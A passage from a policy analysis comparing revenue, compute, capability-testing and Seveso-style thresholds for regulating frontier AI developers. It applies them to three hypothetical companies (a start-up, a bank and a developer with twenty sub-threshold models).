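| $1 billion a year on AI research | Depends on its earlier research | Not covered for this model alone | Covered if it trains them all in one year |
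| EU presumption, above 10<sup>25</sup> | Covered | Not covered | Covered for every model |
| Tested dangerous capability | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests |
| Seveso logic, with 10<sup>26</sup> as the quantity | Covered | Not covered | Depends on whether the models count as one stock |

The start-up's final training run would cost about $140 million at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed. Appenzeller and Perault think this could be only a tenth of the true cost, which would then be $1.4 billion, enough to reach Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold if it all fell in one year. Revenue is also a misleading measure of what this company can afford. A safety programme costing $2 million a year would take a tenth of its revenue but add less than 1.5 percent to the cost of that training run.

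Under the Seveso approach, the start-up would have the full duties because its model is over the threshold, whatever its revenue. Its management system could be simple, and the government could offer advice and lower fines, as OSHA does. It would still have to study what the model could do and plan for an accident. Compute is a much rougher measure than tonnage, so a fair version of the rule would let a company of any size show by testing that its model was harmless, as the EU lets a provider dispute its presumption.

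The bank's model was trained with 1 percent of the compute in the states' threshold. Under the Seveso directive's approach, the bank would have no duties for the model, because 1 percent is within the directive's 2 percent allowance. A revenue trigger would make the bank write a frontier safety framework for a model that might cost less than $1 million to train. Financial regulators may have good reasons to supervise how the bank uses AI to make loans, but those reasons concern that use. If the bank had trained its small model to break into computer networks, a capability test would be the right way to cover it.

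None of the three state laws covers the third developer, despite its $10 billion in revenue. A company must be a frontier developer before it can be a large one, so adding a revenue test to the compute test can remove companies from the more heavily regulated class but never bring one in. Together, the developer's models used 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, sixteen times the threshold. At the same rental price, training them would cost about $1.1 billion, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover the developer if it trained them all in one year. An earlier New York bill might have come closer to covering this developer than the present law does because, as Perault described it, the bill had a threshold of $100 million for a developer's total training costs.

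Under Seveso logic, the developer's twenty models, each at 0.8 of the threshold, would total 16 times the threshold if they counted as stocks at one establishment, which would put the developer in the upper tier. If they counted as separate depots, none would be covered. A regulator could decide between the two by asking whether a single failure could involve several models. If the developer keeps all twenty behind the same security system, one thief could take them all, and if it runs them together as a team of agents, one mistaken instruction could reach every one. Both are reasons to count the models together. If the developer keeps them apart and uses them for unrelated work, the case for adding them is as weak as it is for thirty chlorine depots in thirty towns.

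Even when the models belong together, the sum of their training compute is less informative than a sum of tonnes. Two tanks of chlorine can release twice as much gas as one, but twenty models trained with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each do not have the abilities of one model trained with 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Several may have learned much the same things. A regulator could infer from the total that the developer has a great deal to guard and should study how its models work together. Somebody would have to test the models as a group to find out how dangerous the combination is.
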